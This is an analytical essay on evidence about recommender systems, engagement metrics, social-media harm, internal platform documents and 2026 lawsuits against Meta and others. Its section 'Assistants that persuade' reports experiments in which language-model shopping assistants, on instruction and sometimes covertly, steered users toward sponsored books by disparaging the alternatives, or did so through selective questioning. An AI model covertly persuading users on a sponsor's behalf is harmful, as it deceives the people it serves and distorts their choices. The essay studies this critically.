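Leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.041. This result was statistically significant on its own, but after adjustment for the study's many other outcomes it missed the threshold the researchers had registered in advance. Women aged 18 to 24 improved more, by 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison for emotional state, so it needs a separate test.

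The study mostly compares using each platform with using other apps. People who left Instagram spent as long on their phones as before, and those who left Facebook spent only about nine minutes a day less. If TikTok or YouTube affected participants in similar ways, the experiment would miss any harm the platforms share. Participants' friends also stayed on the platforms, so any fear of missing out would have reduced the benefit of leaving. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Meta employees were among the authors, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

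Smaller trials tend to find larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, mostly of college age. Restricting social media improved depressive symptoms by 0.22 standard deviations, anxiety by 0.19 and well-being by 0.36, though results varied widely between studies. In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 trials and found an average gain of 0.17, which they called weak support for restriction.

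Other reviews find no significant effect. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers only people who gave up social media completely. It found no significant change in good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction, and no sign that longer breaks had a larger effect, according to PsyPost. Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 studies also reached a null result. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed Ferguson's review and objected that it had ignored how long each intervention lasted.

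The reviews draw on many of the same short trials, so they disagree largely because they include different trials and group them differently. The Facebook experiment had more participants than any of the pooled samples, so its estimate deserves more weight for that platform. The larger gains in small trials may be partly real, since many of those trials restricted several apps at once. They may also reflect expectations, because students who have agreed to cut down for their mental health know what the researchers hope to find.

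A null result can also mean that people barely changed their behaviour. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four preregistered experiments in which psychologists at Carleton University asked more than 870 young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Mental health did not improve, but most people exceeded their caps. In the three experiments with a 30-minute cap, participants cut only 12 to 29 minutes from nearly three hours. The phone limits in the self-control experiment reduced use by a similar amount, and there too the gain in well-being, 0.04, was not statistically significant.

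### The dispute over teenagers

Nearly all these participants were adults, though governments are mainly considering restrictions for children. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media has seriously damaged adolescents' mental health. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist, is a prominent critic of this view (Platformer, *Why social media bans are gaining steam*). In *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth*, Odgers, Monika Lind and others reviewed the restriction experiments and found that researchers had left out the young people whom bans would affect. The youngest participants they identified were 16.

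Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* (2026) collected reactions to the article. The lawyer Paloma Llaneza noted that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee. Llaneza also objected that the article rejects trials on adults as a basis for a ban but then uses them to argue that the benefits are small. The second objection has some force, because if the trials can't establish a benefit for 14-year-olds, they can't rule one out either. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, broadly shared the article's conclusions but called it informed opinion, not a systematic review.

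Supporters of restrictions can point to studies that follow young people over time. Dolan (2026), in *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media*, reports that a large review of these studies linked heavier digital media use to more depression and behavioural problems. Such studies can't easily separate the effect of social media from whatever leads unhappy teenagers to use it more. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own Facebook and Instagram data, the estimates differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

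Direct evidence on teenagers has begun to appear. A British government pilot assigned participants aged 13 to 17 to one of three restrictions for a month: 15 minutes a day per platform, no access between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., or removal of all social apps. Well-being, sleep, concentration and family life improved, according to 星島日報's *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026) ("British study finds teenagers' health and family life improved after limits on social platforms"). The teenagers knew which restriction they were under, so their expectations may have affected the results, as in the adult trials.

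Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, could in principle show what happens when a whole age group leaves together. But Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a study of 408 adolescents in which more than 85% of under-16s still used the restricted platforms three months later. Changes in their mental health over that period are therefore weak evidence about the effect of leaving.

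### Counting bad experiences and regrets

Surveys can count harms that engagement data does not record. The Youth Endowment Fund (2026), in *Children, violence and vulnerability*, asked nearly 10,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales about violence. In 2026, 61% had seen violent content on social media, down from 70% the year before. They reported spending an average of 4.3 hours a day on social media.

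Such a survey can show that the experience is common and, if the questions stay the same, whether reports of it are becoming rarer, but not how the content reached teenagers. A recommender may have chosen a video of a fight, a friend may have forwarded it, or the teenager may have searched for it. The Youth Endowment Fund also found that teenagers involved in violence see more violent content online and help to generate it, so a link between viewing and fighting does not show which came first. The fall to 61% could reflect safer feeds, less time online or a change in what teenagers regard as violent.

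Regret is harder to measure because people's answers depend on what they compare their experience with. In the self-control experiment, more than half of participants said they used their phones too much, but only 19% thought phones made their lives worse. Among the American students, 57% of Instagram users would have preferred a world without it, although the average user wanted $47 to give it up for a month. Someone can sincerely give both answers, so asking only one of these questions would mislead a company.

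People also forget, exaggerate and give the answers they think a researcher wants. These errors matter less in a randomised experiment, because they should affect both groups about equally. A question such as "Did you see anything today that you wish you hadn't?" is therefore much more informative in an A/B test than in a national poll. Companies run such surveys but rarely publish the results.

### The platform and its ranking

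Someone who deactivates Instagram loses recommended videos, friends' photographs, messages within the app, advertisements and a way to hear about parties. A deactivation study measures the combined effect of these losses and whatever the person does with the time instead. It could find almost no effect even if the ranking did harm, provided that contact with friends did about as much good. It could also find harm on a platform whose ranking caused none, if people suffered mainly from comparing themselves with their friends.

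The students' answers have the same limitation. A student who was the only one to quit would lose out socially even if the feed were chronological, although a recommender may make this worse by promoting posts that everyone will be talking about the next day. The self-control estimates come closest to measuring what a recommender changes, because the feed affects how hard it is to stop, but they also include web browsing and time spent on friends' posts.

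The experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off isolated the effect of ranking, and it found no clear change in well-being. But even leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations. If ranking accounted for half of that improvement, an experiment with two equal groups would need about 35,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for how people felt beforehand. Outside researchers can seldom recruit that many people. A large platform could run such an experiment on a tiny fraction of its users by adding three questions about mood to a ranking test it was already running.

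## Shops, booking sites and assistants that earn from what they recommend

Shops have better evidence than social networks of what people value, because their customers spend money. A click takes only a moment and may come from curiosity or accident. Someone who pays $60 for a lamp expects it to be worth at least $60, so a recommender tuned for sales has to find things that people want enough to pay for. Consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays, is the nearest thing in shopping research to a measure of user welfare.

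But a sale only shows what the buyer expected at the checkout. A guest may choose a room advertised at $150, which they think is worth $170, and find a $40 resort fee on the last page. If they pay because starting again is too much trouble, the site counts a successful booking, but the guest has paid $20 more than they think the room is worth. A sale doesn't show that the buyer compared the options well, either. Someone may buy the best of three lamps on the screen when there is a better one at the same price on the fourth page. And an impulse purchase at midnight is as poor a guide to someone's considered judgement as an episode watched at the same hour.

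Returns reveal some of these mistakes, but only when the refund is worth the trouble. Suppose the $60 lamp turns out to be worth $45 to its buyer, and sending it back would take $20 worth of time and effort. The buyer keeps it and is $15 worse off, but the shop records a sale with no return, as it would for a satisfied customer.

### Ranking by profit

Companies also earn more from some sales than from others. A booking site takes a commission, which is a share of the price, and a retailer earns a margin, the price minus its costs. Either may also charge sellers for a prominent position. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach reviewed 135 papers on recommenders that use such information in *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023). One of the earliest methods ranks items by the predicted chance of a purchase multiplied by the profit from it. With a term for the customer's benefit, the formula becomes

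Score = P(purchase) × (profit + w × user value)

User value here is the consumer surplus from the purchase. The weight w is how much profit the company would give up to make the customer a dollar better off. The table applies the formula to two invented hotels.

| | Harbour Hotel | Station Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $150 | $150 |
| Commission | $18 (12%) | $30 (20%) |
| Chance that the visitor books | 10% | 7% |
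| Value to the guest above the price | $40 | $15 |
| **Score with w = 0** | **1.80** | **2.10** |
| **Score with w = 0.2** | **2.60** | **2.31** |
| **Score with w = 1** | **5.80** | **3.15** |

A site that ignores user value puts the Station Hotel first. If each visitor considers only the top hotel, this earns the site 30 cents more per visitor and costs visitors an average of $2.95 each. The order changes once w passes about 0.1. Setting w that high may be in the site's own interest, since guests who get a good deal tend to come back. If each dollar of benefit to a guest brings the site 15 cents of future profit, the site should prefer the Harbour Hotel. At only 5 cents, it earns more by recommending the Station Hotel, even over the long run, although that hotel is worse for guests.

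A commission at least gives the site a financial incentive to recommend hotels that visitors will book. The Station Hotel's lower chance of a booking counts against it, and the Harbour Hotel would rank first if the Station Hotel's commission were below about 17%. A fee per click weakens this incentive because the site earns money even when the visitor books nothing. One method in the review combines such fees with the user's predicted interest and caps the number of sponsored items in each list.

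### How far profit-aware research measures effects on buyers

Other methods limit how far profit can change a ranking. Some exclude items that the customer is unlikely to buy, and others keep the new list similar to the original. In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, Jannach and Adomavicius (2017) simulated the trade-off between profit and accuracy, using film ratings and randomly assigned profits averaging $2 per film. They recommended the most profitable films among those with a high enough predicted rating. Assuming every user bought one film from the list, profit rose by about 50% with very little loss of accuracy.

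In a second version of the simulation, the less a film suited users, the less likely they were to buy it. Profit then peaked at a fairly strict rating threshold and fell when the researchers lowered the threshold further. A shop therefore gains less from promoting its most profitable items when customers can decline to buy, but the most profitable list in the simulation still differed from the most relevant one.

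Many of the studies that De Biasio and colleagues describe use simulations or past data and treat predicted relevance as a proxy for the buyer's interest. Such studies can show whether recommendations still match a person's tastes, but not whether the person paid too much or regretted the purchase. Field tests are rarer. In an email experiment that Jannach and Adomavicius cite, recommendations that balanced relevance and profit earned more than those from a simple relevance-based method, and recommendations chosen for maximum profit did not immediately lower customers' trust.

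Trust is a weak test of harm, because customers who never see the better item have no reason to trust the shop less. Companies can also exploit trust. One proposed algorithm favours profitable items while a customer's trust is high and switches to the most relevant ones when trust falls below a threshold. It would respond to dissatisfaction, but still profit at the expense of customers, especially those who trust it most.

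### Personalised rankings that helped shoppers

Evidence from real shops is more favourable to commercial ranking. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* analyses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a single bestseller list with rankings tailored to each customer. Customers shown the tailored rankings searched and bought more. The researchers then fitted a model of search behaviour to infer which objective best explained the retailer's ranking. They found that the tailored rankings gave some weight to profitability but still raised consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that retailers may choose rankings that suit customers in order to keep them.

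That comparison is with a bestseller list, so it doesn't show how much better off shoppers would have been if the retailer had ignored profit. Greminger (2022) found that a ranking designed to maximise revenue could raise consumer welfare almost as much as one designed for welfare alone. This may be partly because a higher position has more effect on cheaper products. But revenue and profit can diverge when sellers pay different commissions, as the two hotels do, so shoppers could lose more under a ranking designed to maximise profit.

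From January 2020 to December 2021, the American furniture retailer Wayfair ran an experiment covering nine million people, in which it showed some customers personalised rankings and others a bestseller list. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) report in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* that customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return a purchase and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Both results suggest that people found products that suited them better, which higher sales alone would not show. One author worked for Wayfair.

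The same study shows how a company can miss a loss to its customers. Korganbekova and Zuber simulated what would happen if Wayfair lost track of customers' browsing after seven days, as it can under the privacy rules of Apple's Safari browser. The ranking became much less accurate, and consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18. Wayfair's immediate profit changed relatively little, because the poorer ranking favoured large sellers whose goods were easier and cheaper to ship. A team that judged the ranking by immediate profit would have seen little reason to fix it, though a team that tracked returns and repeat purchases might have noticed the problem.

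### Hotel rankings and the prices they lead to

Sellers can also respond to a new ranking by changing their prices. The economist Aaron Kaye simulated more personalised recommendations on a hotel booking platform. With room prices fixed, consumer surplus rose by 2.3% of total booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion, while the platform's revenue hardly changed. When hotels adjusted their prices, consumer surplus instead fell by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion.

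*Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing*, a study of pricing software, suggests that a price cut does less to move a product up the list when a site ranks products by how well they suit each customer. Sellers would then have less reason to cut prices, especially if customers look through the products one at a time.

An A/B test on 1% of visitors would detect the 2.3% gain but not the higher prices, because hotels would have little reason to change their rates until everyone saw the new ranking. Similarly, the Wayfair experiment could show that people found more suitable furniture, but not whether sellers would charge more if every customer had a personalised ranking.

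Kaye's result is about how closely a ranking fits each guest, not the commission each hotel pays. Commissions could add to the problem if a site rewarded hotels that paid more and those hotels raised their room rates to cover the cost. De Biasio and colleagues similarly warn that favouring high-margin items could encourage sellers to raise prices.

### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, on the marketplace it runs, so it has a reason to rank them above competitors' products. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) tested whether it does so, using records of 3,019 searches by 184 frequent Amazon shoppers. Amazon's brands appeared about four places higher than products with similar prices, ratings, delivery and relevance to the search. Paid sponsorship was associated with a rise of between six and seven places.

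*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* found a much larger gap of 24 places in more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. It adjusted only for basic product characteristics, which may explain part of the difference. Neither gap proves that Amazon favoured its brands unfairly, because the company may have ranked them by purchase rates or other information that outsiders can't see.

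A higher position doesn't necessarily harm shoppers either. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, who also wrote the 2023 study, tested this in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025) by asking 1,579 people to choose household products on Amazon. A third of those who completed the tasks had the chance to receive one of their choices, along with whatever remained of $50, so they had a reason to choose carefully. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one group.

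People in that group chose products with similar prices and star ratings but far fewer reviews, about 19,000 on average compared with 28,000 in the control group. They didn't search more or visit other shops more often. The researchers used these choices to build a model of what shoppers valued, and then simulated changes to the search results:

| Simulated change | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
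| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.4% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six places | −0.3% |

In the new data, Amazon's brands ranked about six places higher than similar-looking products. Removing this advantage didn't help shoppers, because a sizeable minority preferred those brands and benefited from finding them quickly. In a survey, participants on average valued an Amazon-brand product $1.75 less than a comparable $25 product from another brand, but individual valuations varied widely.

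These results are good evidence that a ranking can favour the company without hurting its customers, but they cover only the short run. If self-preferencing discourages other sellers from developing better products, shoppers could lose in ways that an eight-week study can't detect. The model also relies on an outside estimate of how strongly shoppers respond to prices, and the participants were frequent Amazon customers who shopped on computers. Fradkin began working for Amazon in August 2025, after the three had completed the research.

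### Assistants that persuade

A search page can only move a product up the list, but a conversational assistant can also argue for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared the two in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page, and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so sponsorship did not depend on a book's quality or how well it suited the reader.

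| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought were being promoted. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with zero for participants who noticed no bias. Chat alone made little difference, and most of the effect came from instructing the models to persuade. The models praised sponsored books and described the others briefly or with reservations. Faint praise for the other books and warnings about them predicted a sponsored choice better than enthusiasm for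 the sponsored books did, although the researchers did not vary these tactics separately.

Labels did not reliably protect people. The labelled and unlabelled versions differed by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. The comparison is also less reliable because the two versions ran in separate studies about two weeks apart.

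It is harder to tell whether the steering harmed anyone. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions, and the researchers conclude that persuasion had genuinely convinced people. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the versions with persuasion and barely changed in the search version.

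The $1 offer is a coarse test of value. If the assistant steered a reader from a book worth $6 to them to one worth $2, the reader would still keep the book. Participants also hadn't read their books yet, so their decisions reflected what the assistant had led them to expect. They rated the chat versions as more satisfying than search but were no more confident that the book suited them. So a company that surveyed satisfaction and counted sales would have found no problem with an assistant that nearly tripled how often people chose randomly promoted books.

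The effect may differ for larger purchases, where people have more to lose and more reason to check. Real advertisers would also target likely readers. That could make persuasion more effective but reduce the harm, since more people would receive a book they liked.

Other tests measure what assistants produce or what people expect of them. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include advertisements lowered their performance by roughly 2% on certain benchmarks, which measure the quality of answers, not effects on shopping. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) asked people to imagine a version of ChatGPT with advertisements. Free users tended to prefer it to a subscription, while existing subscribers preferred to keep paying, but participants did not use this version or buy anything.

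An assistant can also favour a product through the questions it asks. For example, if it asks only about battery life, a shopper who cares more about weight may answer truthfully and still get a poor recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. A mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer shoppers through questions did.

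Users may be able to defend themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful. But people have to suspect a bias before they think to make such a request. Salvi and colleagues tested an unlabelled persuasive assistant, and only 22% of the people it tried to steer reported noticing a bias.

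## Internal company documents and court cases

Internal documents record what a company measured, what its staff concluded and what its managers decided, so when a recommender harms users, they sometimes show whether the company misread the users' behaviour or knew about the harm and accepted it. Outside experiments seldom show this. Some of these documents came from employees such as Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who copied thousands of pages and gave them to reporters in 2021. Others came out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant records.

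A memo that gives both a test result and the decision that followed is especially useful, because companies normally keep such trade-offs private. Employees also tend to write more frankly to each other than to the press. But the public sees only the documents that someone has chosen to release. Leakers copy what alarms them, and lawyers quote the sentences that help their clients, sometimes only a few words from a long email. Some documents are drafts, and others give the opinion of one employee whose manager had good reasons to disagree.

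It is also hard to tell how typical the documents are. If a platform ran 10,000 experiments a year, and in 1% of them found a harm and went ahead anyway, it would make 100 such decisions, compared with five if the rate were 0.05%. Either rate could produce the handful of damaging memos that have become public.

### Facebook's points for comments and shares

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over posts from publishers. He presented the change as good for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on the site. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used Haugen's documents to describe the scoring behind the change. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added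 text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on how the people involved were connected.

Before any multiplier, ten long comments earned three times as many points as 100 likes. The points did not depend on what the comments said, so a family quarrel counted as much as congratulations on a new baby. The company also had a commercial reason for the change, because it wanted to reverse a decline in commenting and posting.

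Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded attacks on their opponents. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. These complaints are weak evidence by themselves, because parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone. However, the company's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

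One proposed fix was to remove a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, put it to Zuckerberg. According to her April 2020 memo on the meeting, he was open to testing the fix but would not launch it widely if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook was therefore judging the fix by the same metric that had rewarded the harmful posts. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, replied that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to find and limit the damage.

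Facebook made a related change in September 2020, when it cut the weight of an angry-face reaction to zero. It had once counted each one as worth five likes. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity stayed the same. Facebook had therefore rewarded anger for years without any measurable gain in activity. That looks more like a mistake about what keeps users active than a decision to profit from harming them.

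### Demoting posts that were "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a clearer trade-off. Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts would be rated bad, then tested a feed that ranked those posts lower.

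People who got the test feed saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched how often people opened Facebook, a measure known as sessions. In its summary, the team called the results good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second test, the software demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in the feed than in the first test, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version.

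The company did act on the harm, so it would be wrong to say that it ignored what its users had told it. But the two tests suggest that it was working to a rule like this one:

Reduce "bad for the world" posts as far as possible, provided that sessions do not fall

Under such a rule, the company would not give up any sessions to reduce the harm further, however large the reduction. In the ranking formula for the two hotels, this would be like setting the weight on the guest's benefit to zero whenever that benefit conflicted with profit.

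Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never made a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the paper's sources had no power over such decisions. His first point is compatible with the team's summary, because a fall in sessions can decide the outcome without being the only consideration.

The test is weaker evidence about users' own welfare. The survey asked about harm to the world, much of which would fall on other people. Users may also have opened Facebook less because the feed had lost posts they enjoyed. The result comes from early tests, and the published account gives no figure for the drop in use. YouTube lost watch time when it demoted tabloid-style videos, but that loss reversed within months, and Facebook's might have too.

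Commercial metrics were not the only obstacle to such changes. Employees told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had restricted a tool for demoting "hate bait", posts that break no rules but attract hateful comments, because it would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, disputed this and argued that the tool could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments. Whichever account is right, a company could reject a safety measure for reasons that engagement metrics do not record.

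### TikTok's time limit for teenagers

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, which teenagers can extend by entering a passcode. The following year Kentucky sued the company and redacted parts of its complaint because they quoted confidential documents, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found they could read the redacted passages. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) described those passages for NPR in *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege*.

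TikTok's own tests had found that the tool reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, which was still 47 minutes above the limit. Adults in the self-control experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song cut their use by 22 minutes a day, but they had chosen limits that the phone enforced. Although the two results aren't strictly comparable, they show that a limit can reduce use by much more than TikTok's did.

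According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. This criterion is more revealing than the 1.5 minutes, because a safety tool can fail even when its designers want it to work. If the complaint is right, the tool could succeed by TikTok's standard while teenagers used the app almost exactly as before.

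TikTok replied that the complaint took misleading quotations from outdated documents, and called it irresponsible to publish material under court seal. The objection about the quotations is hard to assess because Kentucky's lawyers selected the passages. Other records might describe further goals for the tool, or show that it helped a small group of heavy users even though the average barely changed.

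### The deactivation study that Meta stopped

In November 2025, details emerged of Project Mercury, a study that Meta had stopped. Meta's scientists had worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study what happens when people deactivate Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to an internal finding quoted by Carrier Management (2025). *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reported on documents that American school districts had obtained in a lawsuit against Meta and other platforms, and that Meta had tried to keep sealed.

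The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work, never published the result and lied to Congress about what it knew. Meta's staff disagreed about the finding, according to TechSpot. At least one researcher argued that Facebook was causing stress through social comparison, and participants in internal discussions compared the company's handling of the data to the tobacco industry's conduct.

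According to Fast Company, Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company was disappointed because the study failed to overcome "expectation effects", in which people may report feeling better simply because they expected to.

This objection is reasonable, but later evidence suggests that Project Mercury's result was in the right direction. Allcott and colleagues had already found that well-being rose when people left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The much larger study before the 2020 election, which did more to control for expectations, still found a small improvement. Project Mercury may therefore have overstated the benefit of leaving, but the published accounts give no effect size to check.

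Meta also took part in the 2020 study, which makes it harder to argue that the company refused to examine the question. But that study appeared in 2025, five years after Meta had seen its own result. In the meantime, users and legislators knew less than the company about a harm that its engagement metrics did not measure.

### Did the launch metric outweigh known harms?

The two Facebook ranking episodes fit the claim that teams detected a harm and a launch metric then outweighed it, because staff had tested or proposed a remedy and managers limited it to protect engagement. The other two episodes are different. TikTok launched its safety tool, but its criteria for success apparently did not require the tool to work. The decision in Project Mercury was whether to continue research that might have led to a launch decision.

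Facebook has also accepted lower engagement. When it reported its results for the last quarter of 2017, Zuckerberg said that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on the site by about 50 million hours a day. That came to roughly two minutes per daily user, compared with TikTok's 1.5 minutes per teenager. The company expected the remaining time to be more valuable, so the change was partly a bet on long-term profit, but a team whose only target was time spent would not have made the change.

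Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an internal test in which Facebook turned off the ranking for a small group of users. Their experience got worse, but the company earned more from them, apparently because they scrolled past more advertisements in search of something interesting. Facebook kept the ranking for everyone else, giving up some immediate revenue for a feed that served users better, though it may have expected the worse feed to drive people away eventually.

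After the 2020 US election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", although its effect on the time users spent on Facebook was unclear. Rosen said that the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

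In these few cases, Facebook accepted lower engagement in an emergency or when its chief executive had chosen the change, as with viral videos. Safety teams that proposed lasting changes had to show that engagement would not fall. This pattern is plausible because a chief executive can trade this year's engagement for next year's, which a team with a quarterly target usually can't do. A larger set of decisions might not follow it.

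Testimony in Tennessee's 2026 trial against Meta suggests that sessions still matter to the company. Instagram's top data scientist told the jury that the goal was to increase teenagers' sessions, not the time they spent, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. The witness admitted that time had also been rising. A target for sessions isn't necessarily safer than a target for time, since a teenager who checks the app 40 times a day produces far more sessions than one who watches for an hour after school.

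According to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits. This is the usual defence of commercial objectives. It may be true of many protections, but the "bad for the world" test shows that Facebook didn't expect it to be true of all of them.

### The Los Angeles verdict

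In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached a verdict in the first of thousands of lawsuits by young people who say social media addicted them. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) describes the case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

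Section 230, a provision of American law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds. During the five-week trial, the defence often objected when questions came close to the content.

The jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said three days later that YouTube would appeal too. KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported both appeals the following week. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex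 and cannot be linked to a single app".

A "substantial factor" does not have to be the only or main cause, so the verdict is compatible with Meta's point about complexity. A civil jury also only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not. If higher courts uphold the verdict, it will establish that two companies failed to take reasonable care and contributed to one person's injuries.

The verdict in Kaley's case doesn't establish how the average user fares. If one user in a million suffered harm worth $3 million and everyone else gained $10, users would still be about $7 better off on average. The small average effects in deactivation studies therefore don't refute Kaley's case, and the verdict doesn't show that those studies missed a large average harm.

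The verdict is also weak evidence about ranking objectives, because a jury that blames a platform's design as a whole does not estimate how much of the harm came from the recommender. Autoplay and endless scrolling would keep people watching even if a feed were chronological, and the lawyers chose which features to target based on what Section 230 allows as well as what does the most damage.

Later cases have produced no more findings of this kind. The next two teenagers whose cases the court had chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, with two plaintiffs, reached jury selection in late October. Meta settled with both plaintiffs, and Snap, the last defendant,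 settled with them on 2 November, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. These settlements left Kaley's verdict as the only one from a Los Angeles jury.

### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

New Mexico's case against Meta comes closer to a finding about young people in general. One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury there found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. The 75,000 figure is a count of legal violations, not an estimate of how many children Meta harmed.

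In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on a separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that he found Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. He also found that these features had contributed to higher rates of depression, anxiety, eating disorders and other problems among young people. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. Meta said it would appeal.

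This ruling names recommendations and concerns a whole state, but it is a judge's assessment of conflicting evidence. It does not give a separate estimate for each feature, so researchers can't use the $567 million to work out how much depression a ranking change would prevent.

Judge Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on someone other than the party whose decisions cause it. The comparison fits most easily where schools and hospitals bear the cost. Teenagers are Meta's users, so harming them could in principle lose the company some business, whereas a factory's neighbours are not its customers.

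Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to show warnings, hide like counts and limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. The order left autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations unchanged. Biedscheid reasoned that competitors use them too, so restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. In Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms, a limit applied to all platforms could solve a similar problem.

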